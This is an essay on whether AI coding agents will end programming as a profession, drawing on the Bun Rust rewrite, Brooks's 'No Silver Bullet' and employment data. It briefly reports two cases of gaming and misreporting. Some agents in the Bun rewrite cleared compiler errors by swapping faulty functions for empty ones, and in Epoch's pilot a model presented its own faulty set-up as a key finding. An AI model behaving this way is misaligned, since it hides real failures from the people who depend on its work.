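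Anthropic's other figures fit this. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without AI, which Anthropic also thought somewhat high. Human review had become a bottleneck. The company still expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and in June it judged the two roughly equal in quality.

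A very high share of machine-written code also has an old precedent. Compilers have written nearly all machine instructions for decades, and programmers kept their jobs because they had moved on to writing in higher-level languages.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. If they release it too early, the program may crash, and if they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and arranges for most memory to be released automatically, but Sumner estimated that translating 535,496 lines into Rust by hand would take three engineers a year, during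 which Bun would get no other improvements.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026 with coding agents. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026) confirmed the main result by inspecting a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and finding the Rust version inside it.

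Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak. One copy translated a file, two others saw only the result and were told to find faults in it, and a fourth corrected them.

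Within about two minutes, agents sharing the same files began to undo each other's work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. The first complete translation did not compile, and at one stage the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Instead of repairing these by hand, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

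The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, once every test passed. It added 1,009,272 lines and was meant to behave exactly as the old version did.

The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one was:

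```
// Zig: the file is added in every build
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust: the version for users omits this whole line
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from the version that goes to users, and here that also removed the step that added the file. As a result, part of Bun's automatic page reloading failed for some users, although it worked in the developers' own test version.

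At list prices, the model use cost about $165,000, or 16 cents per added line. Welsh's slides imply about a tenth of a cent per line. The agents produced nearly 700 tokens for every line that Bun gained, while Welsh had assumed ten, and they read far more than they wrote. At Welsh's rate for an engineer, Sumner's three engineers would have cost about $936,000 for the year. Leaving out Sumner's own time, the agents were nearly six times cheaper, whereas Welsh's slides gave a factor of ten thousand.

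Sumner wrote very little of the Rust, if any, but he chose the task, decided to translate everything at once, designed the process and watched it for most of the 11 days. He read much of the new code beside the old, confirmed that the tests were really running and decided when to merge. He could judge all this because he had written the original. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely, 2026), from a newsletter for software engineers, concludes that a similar project needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens.

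It also helps to have a finished program to copy. The old version of Bun and its tests served as a specification far more detailed than any customer provides, so nobody had to work out what the software should do. Dix thinks this objection undersells the result, because agents can also build new things if someone gives them direction and a way to check their work. He had Fable add two features to his company's database, InfluxDB, with no earlier versions to translate. One worked after 14 hours and the other mostly worked after 28. Dix set out the requirements and the architecture himself, and in August 2026 he did not yet consider either feature ready for customers.

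## Do the earlier failures count against the current predictions?

Dix still had to decide what his two database features should do, and people who doubt that programming is ending think somebody will always have to make such decisions. They include Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media; Jason Gorman, a programming coach; and Boris Gorelik, who teaches in a computer science department.

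Gorelik (2026), in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, argues that each new tool took over a chore but left programmers their "mission" of deciding exactly what a program should do and answering for that decision. COBOL spared them from writing assembly language, 4GLs from building the same forms and reports by hand, and AI now spares them from writing code. Gorman holds that the hard part was always turning vague and contradictory wishes into something logically exact, and thinks this is as true of prompts as it was of punched cards.

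O'Reilly adds cases that nobody remembers as failed predictions. Every maker of early personal computers needed programmers to write the code that ran disks and printers, until Windows supplied it. WordPress later let people build websites without coding, and services such as Stripe made it easy to take payments. Each made an old skill unnecessary for most programmers, but the number of programmers grew each time because more people bought software as it got cheaper.

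Today's pessimism about programming as a career also has a precedent. In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future", but the profession grew for decades afterward. The newspaper's expert, Ezra Ben-Kochav, said that 4GLs and program generators halved the time a project took, and that fewer American students were choosing computer science because demand for programmers was shrinking. Gorelik, who found the clipping, sees the same fall in student numbers today.

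Gorelik concedes that AI now writes code in a way no 4GL did, and the other side builds on that difference. A 4GL produced reports and forms, a CASE tool produced tables and screens, and programmers had to write the rest. A coding agent works in any common language and, unlike The Last One, can also find out whether its finished program does the right thing. After an agent had built the first of Dix's features, which opens the database to other companies' software, he told it to test everything on a running system. It connected two outside programs, found a few bugs and fixed them. It installed the second feature on cloud servers, watched the logs and made repairs as it went.

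Dix concludes that people will soon neither write nor read most code, and will check only how the finished software behaves. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Thorsten Ball (2026) goes a little further and expects that people won't be able to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time. He works on a coding agent, Amp, so he has a stake in the prediction.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Ball also thinks, much as Gorelik does, that building software, as opposed to writing code, will be a more important craft than ever, and that most bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing. Neither side argues that the future of the job is writing code by hand. They disagree about whether trained people will still decide what to build, and how many of them that work will employ.

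### Deciding what to build

Gorelik's distinction between chore and mission resembles one Fred Brooks drew in "No Silver Bullet" in 1986. Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties are part of the problem itself. A payroll program has to follow every oddity of the tax rules, and no programming language makes those rules simpler. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as writing in machine code or waiting hours for a test run.

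Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity within a decade. If essential work takes up a fifth of a project, a tool that removes accidental work can make the project at most five times faster. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work makes up at least nine tenths of the total, and Brooks thought high-level languages had already removed too much of it for that. The disappointing results of CASE tools fit this argument well.

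Brooks's argument applies less clearly to coding agents. He classified difficulties by their source, not by who can resolve them. A compiler cannot work out what a company should do about a customer who has overpaid, but a human analyst can, and a model might be able to as well. The essay therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that a better notation will replace programmers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine able to do the analyst's work will.

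Brooks also observed that customers rarely know what they want until they have tried a version of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. Agents can build one in an afternoon, which helps with the essential part of the work even if the model contributes no judgement.

Two companies have recently measured how agents do on whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole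 rise.

These figures provide little evidence about specification, because an expert had already defined each task. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which describes an earlier OpenAI report. This could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can usually say quite precisely what such code should do, and it is hard to write mainly because it must be fast and reliable. If so, vague instructions are not the only thing holding agents back, and writing code is not yet the mere chore that Gorelik describes.

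Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, came closer to testing judgement. It gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard it sets for employees. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at clearly defined work, including coding, than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. The code ran as written, but a competent researcher would have seen that the set-up was wrong.

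Three weeks later, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The test is somewhat harsher than this result suggests, because Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right first time, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once a model masters it, the test will always show models failing.

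For now, models are weakest roughly where Brooks would have expected. A better test would start with customers who cannot program, such as a clinic that wants a new appointment system. Agents would handle some of the requests and human teams the rest. Both could ask unlimited questions, with no engineer between them and the customers. If the agent-built systems were as likely as the human-built ones to still be in use a year later, specification would no longer be a reason to employ professionals.

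### How much software people will buy

Programming can still need people but employ only a few. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents that staff directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that these agents spend more time waiting for a person than working, and connects this to an old lesson of safety research, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Whether that holds for a whole occupation depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

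The number of developers needed is the amount of software people want divided by the amount each developer produces. If each developer produces three times as much as before, demand for software must also triple to keep the number of jobs the same. A third of the jobs disappear if demand only doubles, and jobs rise by a third if it quadruples. In O'Reilly's example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates, programmers become ten times as productive while the opportunities for using software grow twentyfold, so the number of programmers doubles.

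The calculation also assumes that developers make all the extra software. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers among individual users of the company's coding agent grew 137-fold after August 2025. That growth matters, though the number presumably started very small. If demand quadruples and people outside the profession make half of the total for themselves, developers have only twice as much to make as before, and a third of the jobs disappear after all.

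The economist James Bessen has studied how automation affected jobs in older industries. During the 19th century, machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in the United States, yet the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and when the price fell they bought far more. Once they had enough, they bought little extra cloth when the price fell further, and each improvement in the machines reduced the number of jobs. Bessen found that employment in steel and car making also grew for decades before it declined.

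O'Reilly relies on Bessen's work and accepts that employment falls once demand is satisfied, but thinks software is far from that point. He may well be right, since most organisations still have many things they would like software to do. But the early part of Bessen's curve looks the same whether the peak is five years away or fifty, so past growth in programming jobs cannot show how much growth is left. O'Reilly also cites a finding that wages in the early mills stayed flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years.

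US figures confirm the past growth. The government counts computer programmers, who mainly write code to a given design, separately from software developers, who also work out what to build. Gorelik gives numbers from two sources:

| Source | Year | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2000 | about 700,000 | about 700,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2019 | 425,000 | 1.71 million |
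| Separate official count | 2024 | 121,200 | about 1.7 million |

The last row is not comparable with the first two because the government reclassified the occupations after 2019 and ended the old series for developers. The table therefore cannot show what happened to either group between 2019 and 2024. In the household survey, combined employment in the two occupations grew by about half in 19 years, although the narrower occupation shrank. Some of the shift may reflect changes in the job titles employers use. All of these figures predate coding agents, so they support O'Reilly's account of earlier tools but don't show whether it applies to current ones.

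*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, uses more recent data from the payroll records of ADP, a large American payroll company. By mid-2025, ADP's clients employed nearly 20 per cent fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 than at the peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had grown. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations, after the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole firm.

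The main objection is that the decline began when AI tools could do little more than suggest the next few lines of code. Interest rates had just risen sharply, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 had made software development more expensive for American firms. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for a shock that affects everyone there, but not for one that leads managers to stop hiring junior developers in particular. AI probably explains a larger share of the later decline than of the early decline.

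Anthropic's own staff figures are harder to blame on interest rates, because the company was growing very fast. The main figures, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), show that since early 2025 juniors had fallen from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that, in an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

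The number of juniors may have risen even though their share fell, because the company as a whole had tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff grew at that rate, 14 per cent of the new total is about twice as many juniors as 21 per cent of the old one. Outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The figures show that a company with the best agents prefers experienced people, but not that it needs fewer people in total.

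The disagreement about jobs is the easiest of the three to settle. Settling it requires one continuous count of everyone paid to make software, whatever their job title, over several years in which software keeps getting cheaper. The hiring of young developers offers an earlier sign. If companies start hiring them again when interest rates fall, even as agents improve, then high rates caused most of the drop in hiring. If companies hire everyone except them, AI is the better explanation.

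### What a run of failures can prove

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success when past results are the only evidence. After n failures and no successes, the chance is 1/(n + 2). If COBOL, 4GLs, CASE tools and no-code platforms count as four failures to end programming as an occupation, the fifth tool has a one in six chance of ending it. The record alone therefore does not make the prediction absurd, even if we count the failures as sceptics do.

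The rule also treats the five tools as interchangeable. A past failure counts against a new tool only to the extent that the cause of the failure remains. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which Gorelik includes in his history, spent about 57 billion yen from 1982 on machines that were supposed to reason in logic and converse in something like ordinary language. Cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them within the decade, which has little bearing on coding agents. New Jersey's motor vehicle system was slow because its 4GL used too much computing power, and an agent can write in a faster language. Agents are also mostly free of the old tools' narrowness.

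Two other causes of the earlier failures may still apply. Somebody still has to work out what the software should do, and demand for software may still grow faster than productivity. Both would make it harder for any tool to end programming, however good its code, so on these points the earlier failures do count against the current predictions. But the direct evidence on both points is better, and the history adds nothing to it.

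A long list of dates also overstates the number of independent cases. The Maariv article of 1987 was about 4GLs, which Gorelik had already counted under 1981. The general forecasts by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky in the 1960s, which he also lists, were not about programming in particular. A list of failed predictions also leaves out the ones that came true, and some kinds of programming work did disappear. Hardly anyone writes machine code by hand now, and the keypunch operators who typed programs onto cards are gone.

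A long run of failures can also end abruptly. Railways increased the work for horses for decades, because goods and passengers had to get to and from the stations. Then motor vehicles took over that work too, and the number of working horses collapsed.

Believers in the current predictions can point to a trend that the older tools never had. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of the tasks the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. But 50% is a low standard for software that people depend on. James Martin could also point to a trend in 1981, the falling price of computers. Computers did keep getting cheaper, but his prediction about programmers was wrong. Every new tool differs from the old ones in some way, and the difference matters only if it removes a cause of the earlier failures.

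Companies could find out by recording why projects built by agents fail. If customers mostly abandon these projects because they asked for the wrong thing and the agent built it, the oldest cause still applies and the history is a fair guide. But if agents usually catch such mistakes by asking about them first, as a good analyst would, we can infer very little about what comes next from what happened to 4GLs and CASE tools.
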